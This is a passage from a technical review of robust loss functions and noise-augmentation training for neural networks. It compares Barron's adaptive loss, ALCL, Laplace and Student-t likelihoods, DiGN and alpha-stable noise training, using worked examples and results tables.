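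The scale can be set from the median absolute deviation from the median, which is 0.2, but not from the standard deviation, which the spike alone raises to 20. Multiplying 0.2 by 1.48 gives about 0.3, the standard deviation of Gaussian noise with the same median absolute deviation. A common Huber threshold is 1.345 times this value. With that threshold, the Huber estimate has 95% of the mean's efficiency in Gaussian noise, and here it is 10.07.

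Choosing the scale of the loss is harder when training a network, because residuals are large at first and shrink as the network learns. A scale that suits the trained network can make nearly every target look like an outlier at the start.

A second difficulty with redescending losses is that their total can have several minima. With the Cauchy loss and a scale of 1, the five readings have one minimum at 9.98 and another at 59.92, where the spike's pull balances the weak pulls of the four distant readings. The second minimum is much worse, but gradient descent that starts near 60 will stop there. With the Welsch loss, gradient descent fails even from the mean, because every reading is then about 10 or more scale units away and the combined pull, about $2\times10^{-20}$, is too small to move the estimate. Squared error, absolute error and the Huber loss are convex in the residual, so in this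 example they cause neither problem. With a deep network, training is non-convex whichever loss an engineer chooses.

### Barron's general loss

Barron (2017), in *A General and Adaptive Robust Loss Function*, combined most of these losses in one formula:

$$\rho(r, a, c) = \frac{|a-2|}{a}\left[\left(\frac{(r/c)^2}{|a-2|} + 1\right)^{a/2} - 1\right].$$

Here $c$ is the scale and $a$ is a shape parameter (not the tail parameter of an alpha-stable distribution). The formula approaches squared error as $a$ goes to 2, the Cauchy loss as $a$ goes to 0, and the Welsch loss as $a$ goes to minus infinity. At $a = 1$ it is a smoothed absolute error that resembles the Huber loss. For large residuals, the influence varies as $|r|^{a-1}$ when $a$ is finite and below 2, so it levels off at $a = 1$ and falls toward zero when $a$ is below 1.

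Because the shape parameter $a$ is continuous, training can avoid the extra minima by starting at $a = 2$, where the loss is convex in the residual, and lowering $a$ gradually. The estimate is then already close to most of the data when the loss begins to discount outliers.

Gradient descent can also learn $a$ together with the network's weights, but not from $\rho$ alone. Lowering $a$ never increases $\rho$, so training would simply make $a$ as small as possible. Barron therefore minimises the negative log-likelihood of the matching probability distribution,

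$$\rho(r, a, c) + \ln c + \ln Z(a),$$

where $Z(a)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Going from $a = 2$ to $a = 0$ with a scale of 1 lowers the cost of a residual of 5 by 9.3, but it adds 0.57 to the cost of a perfect prediction. If all other predictions are perfect, the change pays only when more than about one residual in 17 is that large. The constant is infinite for negative $a$, so this method cannot learn shapes beyond the Cauchy loss.

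*Outlier-Robust Nonlinear Moving Horizon Estimation using Adaptive Loss Functions* (2026) objects that the formula has a discontinuity at $a = 0$ and that its shape parameter has an unbounded range. The discontinuity is a minor problem because the loss approaches the same limit from both sides, so a program needs only a special case there. The unbounded range matters more in filters that adapt the shape during use. Da Costa and Modenesi (2026) argue more generally in *Perspectives on Tsallis Statistics for Artificial Intelligence* that models should learn their tail parameter instead of fixing it in advance.

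Barron tested the loss on a network that estimates depth from single photographs in KITTI, a collection of driving recordings. The network learns without depth labels: it predicts how a scene would look from another position, and training compares the prediction with a real photograph taken there. The original loss was the absolute difference between pixel colours. Barron applied the new loss to wavelet coefficients, which describe an image by position and level of detail, and also removed some parts of the model that no longer helped. The figures are an average of seven error measures:

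| Loss | Average error |
|---|---|
| Original network, rerun by Barron | 0.398 |
| Smoothed absolute error ($a = 1$) | 0.356 |
| Cauchy ($a = 0$) | 0.350 |
| Squared error ($a = 2$) | 0.349 |
| $a$ lowered from 2 to 0 during training | 0.341 |
| $a$ learned for each coefficient | 0.332 |

The learned version reduced the error by 17%, but fixing $a = 1$, which is almost the original loss on a different representation of the image, already gave nearly two thirds of that reduction. Squared error did as well as the Cauchy loss. Learning a separate value of $a$ for each coefficient lowered the error by about 5% compared with the best fixed value, so the experiment supports adaptation more than robustness. In a separate test on aligning sets of 3D points, more negative values of $a$ worked better when the noise was strong.

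### The Adaptive Log-Correntropy Loss

Kundu and colleagues take adaptation further with the Adaptive Log-Correntropy Loss (ALCL), in which training adjusts both the shape and the scale:

$$\rho(r) = \ln\left[1 + \left(\frac{|r|}{\sigma}\right)^{a}\right], \qquad a > 1.$$

At $a = 2$ this is the Cauchy loss. The influence peaks at $|r| = \sigma(a-1)^{1/a}$ and then falls roughly as $a/|r|$. Smooth functions keep $a$ above 1 and $\sigma$ positive, and $\sigma$ also has fixed upper and lower limits. For colour images, each channel has its own $\sigma$.

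Autoencoders were trained to turn noisy images into clean ones, and classifiers were then trained on the features in the autoencoders' narrowest layer. The images were handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), everyday objects (CIFAR-10) and house numbers (SVHN). The noise combined a Cauchy value at each pixel with occasional spikes of fixed size. At the high level for the grey images (MNIST and Fashion-MNIST), the Cauchy scale was 1.5 times the whole brightness range, so half of the Cauchy values were larger in magnitude than that. Spikes of half the brightness range also hit 20% of pixels, but they added little. The high level for the colour images used a Cauchy scale of 0.2 and spikes at 2% of locations, the same settings as the low level for the grey images.

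The main rival was a generalised correntropy loss whose shape and scale Kundu and colleagues tuned beforehand and then held fixed. These are the percentages of images classified correctly:

| Dataset and noise | Squared error | Tuned correntropy | ALCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, high | 83.45 | 85.82 | 88.20 |
| MNIST, low | 97.27 | 97.29 | 97.74 |
| Fashion-MNIST, high | 71.73 | 72.24 | 74.77 |
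| Fashion-MNIST, low | 85.40 | 85.77 | 85.86 |
| CIFAR-10, high | 54.07 | 57.91 | 58.58 |
| CIFAR-10, low | 66.38 | 69.30 | 70.03 |
| SVHN, high | 71.50 | 72.15 | 73.66 |
| SVHN, low | 85.56 | 85.86 | 85.98 |

ALCL had the highest average in every comparison. Over five runs, its lead was statistically significant in seven of the eight comparisons with squared error and in five of the eight with the tuned rival. Some of this lead may come from a penalty on large weights, which only the ALCL networks had. Kundu and colleagues left it out of the other networks because preliminary tests showed no benefit.

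It is also unclear whether the learned parameters made the loss robust. The training objective omits the normalising term that Barron found necessary, so a larger $\sigma$ gives a smaller loss for any nonzero residual, and gradient descent increases $\sigma$ until it reaches its limit. When $\sigma$ is much larger than the residuals, the loss is close to $(|r|/\sigma)^a$, which is rescaled squared error at $a = 2$. Kundu and colleagues do not report the final values of $a$ and $\sigma$. They cite the steady fall in the ALCL training loss as evidence of good convergence, but a rising $\sigma$ would lower that loss even if the reconstructions stopped improving.

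The paper tests ALCL only on reconstruction under controlled mixtures of Cauchy noise and spikes, a limitation it acknowledges. It does not test asymmetric noise, time-correlated noise or noise that changes abruptly, and it leaves the use of ALCL as a classification loss to future work.

### Heavy-tailed likelihoods for uncertainty

Some networks predict the size of their own error as well as the answer. The usual Gaussian version outputs a standard deviation $\sigma$ and minimises $\ln\sigma + r^2/(2\sigma^2)$, so an outlier in the training targets distorts both outputs. Nair, Hochgeschwender and Olivares-Mendez (2022), in *Maximum Likelihood Uncertainty Estimation*, replaced the Gaussian with a Laplace distribution of scale $s$:

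$$\rho = \ln(2s) + \frac{|r|}{s}.$$

Nair and colleagues tested networks on a noisy sine curve with up to half as many outliers as original data points. The predictions of the Gaussian network and of an ensemble of networks broke down at 10% outliers, and the Laplace network performed best on both predictions and uncertainties. They then trained networks to estimate depth from 27,000 indoor photographs, using depth targets that contained simulated errors of a Kinect depth camera. Every method did worse than when trained on clean targets, but the Laplace network's performance changed least. On nine ordinary regression datasets, its performance was comparable with that of the others.

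A Laplace distribution limits an outlier's effect on the prediction more than its effect on the estimated uncertainty. For a constant prediction, the best $s$ is the average absolute residual, which still grows linearly with the size of an outlier. With the five readings, the spike raises the fitted Gaussian $\sigma$ from 0.15 to 20 and the Laplace $s$ from 0.125 to 10.1. The scale of a fitted Cauchy distribution rises only from 0.09 to 0.14.

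Later work has mostly favoured the Student-t distribution. *Rethinking Likelihood distributions* (Hsia, Heyen and colleagues, 2026) compared it with Gaussian and skewed likelihoods in Bayesian neural networks, which learn a distribution over each weight instead of a single value. The Student-t had 5 degrees of freedom throughout. On power-plant output and German electricity demand, it gave significantly better predicted distributions in 17 of 18 combinations of dataset and network. In a larger artificial task, it had lower squared error in 13 of 16 settings, even though the noise was Gaussian.

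That last result is surprising, but the training method may explain it. Hsia and colleagues calculate the spread of the likelihood from only ten random draws of the network's weights during training. A Gaussian error divided by such a rough estimate of its spread has heavy tails, so a Student-t likelihood can fit better even when the noise is Gaussian. *Mask2Cause* (2026), a study of how to find causal links between time series, reports the more familiar pattern. Replacing a Gaussian likelihood with a Student-t one raised its F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) from 0.495 to 0.815 on heavy-tailed data, but lowered it from 0.970 to 0.539 on Gaussian data.

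Hsia and colleagues also found that training failed with 2 degrees of freedom, where the squared error was about 400 times as large as with 5. They set the Student-t scale to match a finite variance, using the factor $\sqrt{(\nu-2)/\nu}$. That factor is zero at $\nu = 2$, so the failure is not evidence against very heavy tails.

### Skewed noise and rare events

With symmetric noise, the mean, median and peak of the distribution coincide, so the choice of loss mainly affects how precisely a network estimates them. With skewed noise, the three differ, and the loss determines which one the network estimates. Barron notes that squared error estimates a mean, a smoothed absolute error something close to a median, and the Welsch loss a local peak. For a lognormal distribution (the exponential of a standard Gaussian), the mean, median and peak are 1.65, 1 and 0.37.

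A robust loss can give the wrong answer in a very dark photograph, because absolute error trains a network to predict the median of its targets rather than the mean. Suppose a pixel receives 0.5 photons on average and a network learns to predict its brightness using single noisy exposures as targets. About 61% of the targets are zero, so absolute error teaches the network to output black, while squared error gives the correct value of 0.5. If the skew comes from corruption instead, as when fog makes a minority of laser range readings too short, the median is the better target.

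The lognormal tests by Hsia and colleagues show the same conflict. The Gaussian likelihood had significantly lower squared error in 10 of 16 settings and the Student-t likelihood in none, but the Student-t likelihood predicted the whole distribution better in 13. They suggest that the long tail pulls the Student-t estimate upwards. The Student-t influence function instead implies that the estimate is too low because distant values have too little influence on it.

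A robust loss also cannot distinguish a false target from a true one that is rare. If a depth network sees a thin pole 5 metres away but predicts the wall behind it at 30 metres, the residual is 25 metres even though the label is right. Under a Cauchy loss with a scale of 1 metre, this pixel's pull is 0.08, a twelfth of the pull from an error of 1 metre. Under the Huber loss both errors pull equally, so a network that can recognise poles should eventually learn their depth. Under a redescending loss such as this Cauchy loss, it may never do so, because the pull falls towards zero as the error becomes large.

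Learned uncertainty can similarly weaken the pull of difficult inputs, even with a Gaussian likelihood. A residual $r$ pulls on the prediction with strength $r/\sigma^2$, so a network that raises its predicted $\sigma$ from 1 to 10 on these inputs reduces their pull a hundredfold. *CAAL* (2026), a paper on choosing which atmospheric data to label, describes this weakening in noisy regions as a known problem. Engineers can guard against it by inspecting the examples with the largest residuals and measuring squared or absolute error separately on rare cases.

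### Whether robust losses make perception robust

The claim that these losses limit the pull of outliers holds best for corrupted targets, such as the Kinect depths above, and for networks that must reproduce a corrupted input, such as the sea-clutter radar autoencoder described earlier. Even with bad targets, the protection is incomplete. A single estimate of five readings has to compromise between them, but a large network can fit both the four good readings and the spike if their inputs differ. *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (2021) warns that a model can still overfit wrong labels when its loss is robust in theory. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) confirms the problem for newer classification losses. In several of its tests, accuracy with these losses rises quickly at first and then stalls or falls.

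Corrupted training inputs are harder to handle, because an example's effect on the weight is $\psi(r)$ multiplied by $\partial f/\partial w$, and a robust loss limits only the first factor. Suppose the model is $f(y) = wy$ with $w = 1$, and a spike changes an input from 1 to 50 while its target stays at 1. The residual is then −49 and the second factor is 50. The size of the effect is 2,450 under squared error, 50 under the Huber loss and about 2 under the Cauchy loss, with both scales set to 1. A redescending loss therefore helps a good deal against isolated spikes, but it does not reduce the bias that dense Gaussian input noise causes. If the signal is also Gaussian, all these losses give the same slope, $0.8u$, as squared error did in the earlier example.

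An ordinary network does not use its loss function after training. If the training data are clean and $z = us$ exactly, minimising squared error, Huber loss or Cauchy loss gives the slope $u$, and a later input spike of 50 adds $50u$ to the output in each case. The five-reading example is different because it applies the loss to the readings at the moment of use. Some Kalman filters also do this, with Huber-type steps that limit the effect of each new measurement. When Nair and colleagues changed the input images of their depth networks in harmful directions, the error grew for every loss they tested, including the Laplace loss.

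The ALCL networks classified noisy images better, but all of them, including the ones with squared error, had trained on noisy inputs with clean targets, which is a form of noise augmentation. The choice of loss changed the result by at most 5 percentage points beyond the effect of that training, so the results are not a clear counterexample.

In *AugLoss*, Otstot, Yang and colleagues (2022) treat wrong labels and noisy inputs as separate problems. They use a robust loss for the labels and AugMix, which trains on mixtures of altered copies of each image, for the inputs. To test protection against each problem, they train on noisy labels and test on corrupted images. They report that the combination beat either remedy alone at every level of label noise they tried, and that no single robust loss was best throughout.

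## Adding random noise during training

Unlike a robust loss, noise augmentation directly trains the network's response to noisy inputs. A short calculation gives its effect on the network when the noise is small and the loss is squared error.

### A penalty on the gradient

Take a network with a single output $f$, a clean input $s$ and its target $z$. Add noise $n$ with zero mean and an independent variance of $\sigma^2$ on each input value. Close to $s$, the output is

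$$f(s+n) \approx f(s) + g^{\top}n + \tfrac12 n^{\top}Hn,$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the input and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives. Squaring the error and averaging over the noise gives, up to terms in $\sigma^2$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(f(s+n)-z)^2\right] \approx (f(s)-z)^2 + \sigma^2\lVert g\rVert^2 + \sigma^2\,(f(s)-z)\,\mathrm{tr}\,H.$$

The first term is the ordinary squared error, and the second is a cost for sensitivity to the input. The third is awkward because it can be negative without limit, so a program that minimised this formula directly could run away. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise Is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that training can do without it. The noise changes the best network only by an amount proportional to $\sigma^2$. Without noise, a sufficiently flexible network outputs the average target for each input, so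 its residuals average to zero there. With noise they average to something of order $\sigma^2$, which makes the third term of order $\sigma^4$. This leaves

$$(f(s)-z)^2 + \sigma^2\lVert g\rVert^2.$$

Tikhonov regularisation adds to the loss a penalty that favours smooth solutions. The argument that training with noise is equivalent to this assumes that the network can fit the average target. According to Yuan and colleagues, An objected in 1996 that the equivalence is not exact, because noise also adds a term that depends on the residuals. The objection matters most for a network too small to fit its data.

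The second derivative of the straight line $f(y) = wy$ is zero, so the formula is exact. The penalty is $\sigma^2 w^2$, and the best slope is the same reduced slope that input noise produced in the first section, which is $0.8u$ when the noise has a quarter of the signal's variance. This reduction in slope causes both the bias on clean inputs and the protection against noise.

If the noise has covariance $\Sigma$, the penalty becomes $g^{\top}\Sigma g$. For the two pixels with a correlation of 0.9, training on the coloured noise gives a penalty of 1.9 for the averaging filter and 0.1 for the differencing filter. White noise of equal power gives a penalty of 1 for both. If a network is trained on white noise and then used under this coloured noise, its training has penalised differencing ten times as strongly as necessary and averaging only about half as strongly as it should have.

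Bishop proposed minimising the penalised error directly as a practical alternative to adding noise. In a second paper, *Regularization and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks* (Bishop, 1995), he argued that regularisation should be the method of choice for most practical applications. That advice suits small noise, where the formula is accurate. Adding noise also works when the noise is far too large for the expansion to be accurate.

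### Why the expansion fails for heavy tails

The penalty is proportional to the noise variance, which is infinite for alpha-stable noise with $\alpha$ below 2. With such noise on the input of the straight line, the expected squared error is infinite for every slope except zero. Student-t noise with 3 degrees of freedom has a finite variance, but the next terms of the expansion depend on its fourth moment, which is infinite.

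Clipping the input to a fixed range makes all the moments finite but does not rescue the formula. A spike can still move a pixel across the whole range, and the slope at the clean value says little about what happens at the other end. For very rare spikes, a different calculation works. Suppose that each input value has a small probability $p$ of jumping to an extreme, and that two jumps in one input are unlikely. If $L$ is the loss and $s^{(j)}$ is the input with value $j$ replaced by the extreme,

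$$\mathbb{E}[L] \approx L(s) + p\sum_j \left[L(s^{(j)}) - L(s)\right].$$

Training on spikes therefore penalises the full change that a spike causes, whereas training on small noise penalises the slope. In max-pooling, for example, the gradient penalty applies only to the largest value in each window, but the spike formula applies to the others too. This is one reason why a network that is robust to mild Gaussian noise may not be robust to spikes.

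### Tuned and adversarial noise

*A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (Rusak, Schott et al., 2020) showed that training a ResNet-50 with additive Gaussian or speckle noise, at a carefully tuned strength, was enough to match the previous best result on ImageNet-C. The same approach worked on MNIST-C, a corrupted version of the MNIST handwritten digits. Gaussian augmentation was already an old technique, but robustness researchers had mostly passed over it for more elaborate ones.

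Speckle noise multiplies each pixel by a random factor, so bright pixels receive more noise than dark ones. Yuan and colleagues classify it as heavy-tailed. This is partly right for a whole image, because mixing pixels with different noise levels produces more extreme values than a single Gaussian with the same variance. But the noise at any one pixel is Gaussian, and its level cannot exceed the level at the brightest pixel.

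Rusak and colleagues then let a second network choose the noise. Their noise generator, a small network with weights $\phi$, defines a distribution $p_\phi$ from which training draws the noise for each pixel. The classifier, with weights $\theta$, tries to lower the loss and the generator tries to raise it:

$$\min_\theta \max_\phi\; \mathbb{E}_{n\sim p_\phi}\left[L\left(f_\theta(s+n), z\right)\right].$$

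This game needs a limit on the size of the noise, or the generator could win by making the image unreadable. Ordinary adversarial training searches for the most harmful change to each image. Here the noise stays random and only its distribution is adversarial, which is closer to what a sensor does. Joint training improved robustness more than training with the tuned noise did. The preprint describes the learned noise as uncorrelated, while the abstract of the published version describes it as locally correlated. Correlation between nearby pixels makes the training noise a little closer to real camera noise, but it cannot reproduce an offset that covers a whole row or colour channel.

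### DiGN and a range of noise levels

A fixed noise level has the weakness that a network can adapt to that level alone. Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis (2021), in *Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*, draw a new standard deviation for each noisy copy, uniformly between 0 and $\sigma_{\max}$. Their method, DiGN, minimises the loss on the clean image plus a consistency term:

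$$L(f(s), z) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\sigma,n}\left[D\left(p(s)\,\Vert\,p(s+n)\right)\right].$$

Here $p$ is the list of class probabilities that the network outputs, and $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two lists agree and grows as they differ. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.2 or 0.3. For small noise, the consistency term is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma_{\max}^2}{6}\sum_k p_k \lVert\nabla \ln p_k\rVert^2,$$

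where the gradients are with respect to the input. This is the classifier's version of Bishop's penalty, and it contains no residual term because the comparison is between two outputs of the network instead of between an output and a target. The noise in the experiments was not small, though. On CIFAR-10, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1, $\sigma_{\max}$ was 0.2, which gives a norm of up to about 11 over the 3,072 values of an image. The formula is a motivation for DiGN more than an explanation of its results.

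The table gives accuracies for a ResNet-18, in per cent. The noise columns average accuracy over impulse and shot noise at five severities, and also over speckle noise for the two CIFAR datasets. They exclude Gaussian noise because DiGN trains on it.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, noise | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, noise | Tiny-ImageNet, clean | Tiny-ImageNet, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
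| Ordinary | 94.3 | 60.3 | 75.8 | 30.6 | 59.1 | 24.5 |
| AugMix | 94.9 | 85.0 | 76.4 | 57.0 | 60.4 | 31.3 |
| Gaussian noise at varied levels | 91.6 | 89.9 | 67.8 | 65.5 | 51.3 | 37.3 |
| DiGN | 93.6 | 90.9 | 72.8 | 68.4 | 56.0 | 39.5 |

Nearly all of the robustness came from the varied noise. The consistency term added 1 to 3 points on noisy images and recovered 2 to 5 of the points that plain noise training had lost on clean ones. Some of that recovery may instead come from the ordinary loss on clean images, which DiGN also computes and plain noise training does not.

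The same experiments give some evidence that varying the noise level helps. A network trained at a fixed standard deviation of 0.1, the average of DiGN's range on CIFAR-10, scored 85.2% on noisy images, while one trained with varied levels but without the consistency term scored 89.9%. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the fixed-level method also adds noise at test time and averages ten predictions.

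DiGN also reduced the root-mean-square gap between the network's confidence and its accuracy on noisy CIFAR-10 images, from 30.4 percentage points to 5.6. But it was less effective against corruptions other than noise, which fits the earlier finding that Gaussian augmentation helps mainly at high frequencies. Over all corruptions, a DenseNet-121 scored 85.1% with DiGN, 87.9% with AugMix and 90.0% with both.

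These scores are probably a little optimistic, because Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis chose the settings to get a high score on noisy images and kept the version of each network that did best on the clean test set.

Noise has since become one part of larger training methods, as with the noise squares that Zhang and colleagues added to DINOv2 training in 2025. Many engineers also start from a model pretrained on millions of web images. The gains in the table were measured against small networks with ordinary training, so they are a poor guide to how much adding noise would help today.

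### Training on alpha-stable noise

Yuan and colleagues asked whether the training noise should have heavy tails. They used two image datasets and two sets of time series:

| Dataset | Task | Training and test examples | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ten handwritten digits | 60,000 and 10,000 | Three fully connected layers of 3 units |
| CIFAR10 | Ten kinds of object | 50,000 and 10,000 | ResNet-20 |
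| ECG200 | Normal heartbeat or heart attack | 100 and 100 | VGG-13 |
| LIBRAS | 15 hand movements in Brazilian sign language | 90 and 90 | One recurrent layer of 128 units |

For each $\alpha$ of 2, 1.9, 1.5, 1.3, 1, 0.9 and 0.5, they made ten noisy copies of the training data, added the clean data and trained a network on the result. They tried a range of dispersions for each $\alpha$ and reported the best. They clipped the noisy images to the range 0 to 1 but did not clip the time series. They then tested every network on clean data and on noise with each $\alpha$, and repeated each experiment five times.

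They also tried two ways of combining six of the distributions, leaving out $\alpha = 0.5$. In the "multiple" version, each noisy example has one $\alpha$, and the training set contains two copies of the data for each $\alpha$. In the "mixture" version, each noise value comes from one of the six distributions, chosen at random. Multiple noise worked better, probably because mixture noise puts some heavy-tailed values into almost every image, so the network rarely trains on plain Gaussian noise.

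Among the single distributions, $\alpha = 1$, or Cauchy noise, was usually the best choice across the test noises. It was also at least about as good as Gaussian training noise when the test data were clean or had Gaussian noise. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the networks coped well with very spiky test noise, but results on ECG200 were unstable. The improvements in average accuracy over the test noises were, in per cent:

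| Comparison | MNIST | CIFAR10 | ECG200 | LIBRAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cauchy noise against clean training | 21.36 | 57.63 | 15.14 | 50.24 |
| Cauchy noise against Gaussian noise | 0.65 | 7.88 | 7.62 | 15.67 |
| Multiple noise against Gaussian noise | 2.01 | 7.45 | 7.65 | 14.43 |

Adding noise of any kind gave most of the benefit over clean training. Yuan and colleagues observe that heavy tails helped less on images than on time series, and suggest that clipping is the cause. The results only partly fit the observed pattern. LIBRAS (time series) gained most and MNIST (images) least, but CIFAR10 (images) gained slightly more than ECG200 (time series). Each dataset also had a different type of network, and three units per layer is a severe bottleneck for telling ten digits apart.

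Clipping weakens Cauchy noise and also changes its kind, so a network trained on the clipped noise is in effect trained on fine grain and salt-and-pepper noise together. With a dispersion of 0.1, about an eighth of mid-grey pixels become pure black or pure white, while half move by less than 0.1. Gaussian noise with the same median size would turn fewer than one in a thousand pure black or pure white.

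That fits the results on CIFAR10-C, where the tests use ordinary corruptions instead of alpha-stable noise. The figures are percentages of images labelled correctly, for all corruptions and for five examples:

| Training | All | Impulse noise | Spatter | Gaussian blur | Defocus blur | Glass blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 60.45 | 49.11 | 67.40 | 60.68 | 66.86 | 33.44 |
| Gaussian noise | 65.29 | 62.99 | 67.38 | 60.91 | 64.69 | 58.31 |
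| Multiple noise | 68.46 | 74.23 | 70.99 | 67.85 | 70.25 | 65.45 |
| Cauchy noise | 68.91 | 75.56 | 71.57 | 66.86 | 69.40 | 66.63 |

Training with Cauchy noise beat training with Gaussian noise by 12.6 points on impulse noise, as one would expect. It also gained 5 to 8 points on the three kinds of blur, which, unlike impulse noise, do not resemble spikes. The average covers at least 15 corruptions, so impulse noise accounts for less than 1 point of the 3.6-point overall advantage.

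The results differed on MNIST-C, where multiple noise averaged 51.5%, compared with 46.3% for Cauchy noise and 45.6% for Gaussian noise. If engineers do not know how heavy the tails of the sensor noise are, they have more reason to choose multiple noise, which was also within half a percentage point of the best result on CIFAR10-C.

Yuan and colleagues also argue that networks trained on heavy-tailed noise should generalise better because they have more weights close to zero. Their own MNIST-C results are evidence against this. Training on Gaussian noise gave fewer near-zero weights than clean training but higher accuracy, and training on Cauchy noise gave more near-zero weights than training on multiple noise but lower accuracy.

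The baseline is a larger reason for doubt, because the best average in the table, 68.9%, is below the 77% that Yin and colleagues' network reached on the same benchmark with ordinary training. DiGN, which uses only Gaussian noise, scored 89.4% on impulse noise with a ResNet-18, 14 points more than the ResNet-20 trained on Cauchy noise. The networks and training differ too much to tell which noise is better, but DiGN's result shows that a network can reach high accuracy on impulse noise without heavy-tailed training noise, at least when the Gaussian noise covers a range of levels.

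Another weakness is that the paper doesn't mention any validation data for choosing the dispersion. If it was chosen on the test sets, the best setting will look better than it is. The Gaussian networks had the same advantage, so this would distort the comparison less than the absolute scores. But LIBRAS has only 90 test examples and ECG200 has 100, so a single example changes the score by about one percentage point, and one noise could look better than another by chance.

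These experiments also drew all their noise independently for each value, so they did not test bursts of spikes or slow drift, although electrocardiograms, one of the four applications, commonly have a wandering baseline.

### Noise that enters before there is an image

A single-pixel camera has one detector instead of a grid. It modulates the light from the scene with a sequence of patterns and records the total brightness for each, and a program reconstructs the picture from these readings. In *The Lift Spectrum*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) used 512 readings to find the outline of an object in a scene of 128 by 128 pixels. Their experiment is a clean test of how far the benefit of noise training extends beyond the noise levels it covers.

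One of their methods reconstructs an image and gives it to a segmentation network, which marks the pixels that belong to the object. Han and colleagues first trained this network on noise-free reconstructions. They then retrained it with Gaussian noise on the readings, either always at an SNR of 20 decibels or at random levels between 10 and 40. The score is the area where the marked and true outlines overlap, as a percentage of the area that either covers. These are the results for handwritten digits:

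| Training of the segmentation network | 40 dB | 30 dB | 20 dB | 15 dB | 10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 57.9 | 57.8 | 36.0 | 13.2 | 0.6 |
| Noise at 20 dB | 55.7 | 57.9 | 57.8 | 49.1 | 33.5 |
| Noise from 10 to 40 dB | 57.3 | 57.9 | 57.3 | 55.4 | 49.9 |

Training at 20 decibels restored the score at that level, which shows that the noisy readings still contained the necessary information. That network's score dropped by 24 points at 10 decibels, where the noise has about three times the amplitude. The network with mixed training lost only 7 points, although 10 decibels was at the edge of its training range. Part of this loss may be unavoidable, and part may come from the sampling, because levels were drawn uniformly in decibels and only a sixth of the training images were noisier than 15 decibels.

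The stage at which noise is added also matters. Han and colleagues added it to the readings before reconstructing the image. Each reading affects every pixel, so independent noise on 512 readings becomes correlated noise over 16,384 pixels. Adding white noise to the reconstructed image instead would have trained the network on noise with the wrong spectrum.

A second method, which skips the image and works directly from the readings, scored between 56.1 and 56.3 at every noise level without any noise training. It is a better pipeline for this noise, which is some reason to change the design instead of the training data, but its network is not necessarily more robust. The network rescales its input by a range that depends mostly on one very large reading, the total brightness. At 20 decibels, the noise therefore disturbed its input by at most 0.4% of that range, compared with 3.5 to 6.7% for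 the network that receives reconstructed images.

The retraining test used one dataset, one training run per network and only Gaussian noise. In a separate simulation of photon noise, the network trained on clean reconstructions also failed, but Han and colleagues did not test whether training with Gaussian noise would have prevented this.

### Correlated noise inside the network

Noise can also be added at a later layer. In the experiment described earlier, Preble and colleagues added noise at a middle layer, using the covariance of the changes that an image modification causes there. The corresponding penalty $g^{\top}\Sigma g$ makes the later layers less sensitive in the directions in which the modification moves their input. Earlier methods learned the covariance by gradient descent, but Preble and colleagues computed it directly from pairs of clean and modified images.

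The noise had the same total variance in every version, so only its structure differed. These are percentages of clothing images (Fashion-MNIST) that the network labelled correctly:

| Test images | Full covariance | Separate variances, no correlation | Equal variances, no correlation | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 82 | 70 | 62 | 59 |
| Impulse noise | 82 | 72 | 69 | 57 |
| Changed brightness | 84 | 61 | 44 | 57 |
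| Changed contrast | 49 | 18 | 16 | 23 |
| Elastic distortion | 77 | 79 | 79 | 79 |

Correlations in the added noise helped even against noise that is independent from pixel to pixel. This is plausible because neighbouring filters in a convolutional layer share pixels, so white noise in the image is correlated by the time it reaches the second layer. For brightness and contrast, adding uncorrelated noise of equal variance was worse than adding none.

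Gaussian and impulse noise were exceptions to the poor transfer described earlier, because the covariance from either one worked well against the other. Some protection also carried over between brightness and snow. A larger noise variance lowered accuracy on clean images, and natural changes such as motion blur needed less variance than adversarial attacks.

The method requires pairs of clean and corrupted images, and an engineer who has those could train on the corrupted ones directly. Preble and colleagues did not test that alternative. They compared their method with Gaussian input noise only on adversarial attacks, against which ordinary adversarial training worked better than their method. The full covariance matrix also becomes impractical in large layers, since 100,000 activations would require 10 billion entries. Preble and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept, and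 its main value for sensor noise is the evidence that the shape of the training noise matters as well as its power.

### Choosing the type, level and mixture

Training noise should be added where the sensor's noise enters, before any clipping, colour processing or reconstruction, so that these later steps give it the right correlations and limits. If the sensor itself produces correlated errors, such as the row noise described earlier, white noise is a poor substitute even at much higher power, because it mostly averages out along a row while the shared offset does not. A few random row, column or channel offsets are easy to add, but the colour-correction results of Mohammadi and colleagues suggest that a network may not learn to remove an offset it can only estimate patch by patch.

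*Data Augmentation in Training CNNs* (2023) recommends speckle over Gaussian noise, partly because speckle did better in six comparisons and worse in three. If each comparison were a coin toss, speckle would have a lead at least that large about a quarter of the time. Speckle is also the wrong noise for dark scenes, because it leaves black pixels unchanged, whereas read noise alters them. The paper's advice on salt-and-pepper noise is better founded. Networks trained on Gaussian or speckle noise did not cope well enough with it, so the paper suggests filtering out the spikes or alternating salt-and-pepper with Gaussian noise during training. Alternating keeps each kind of noise in separate examples, as Yuan and colleagues' multiple noise does.

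The same study suggests setting the noise level so that the mean structural similarity between the noisy and clean images falls to 0.8. This index compares local brightness, contrast and pattern, and equals 1 for identical images. It puts different kinds of noise on one scale, which is useful when nothing is known about the sensor. A measured noise level is a better guide if available, because the sensor may be much cleaner or noisier than this target implies.

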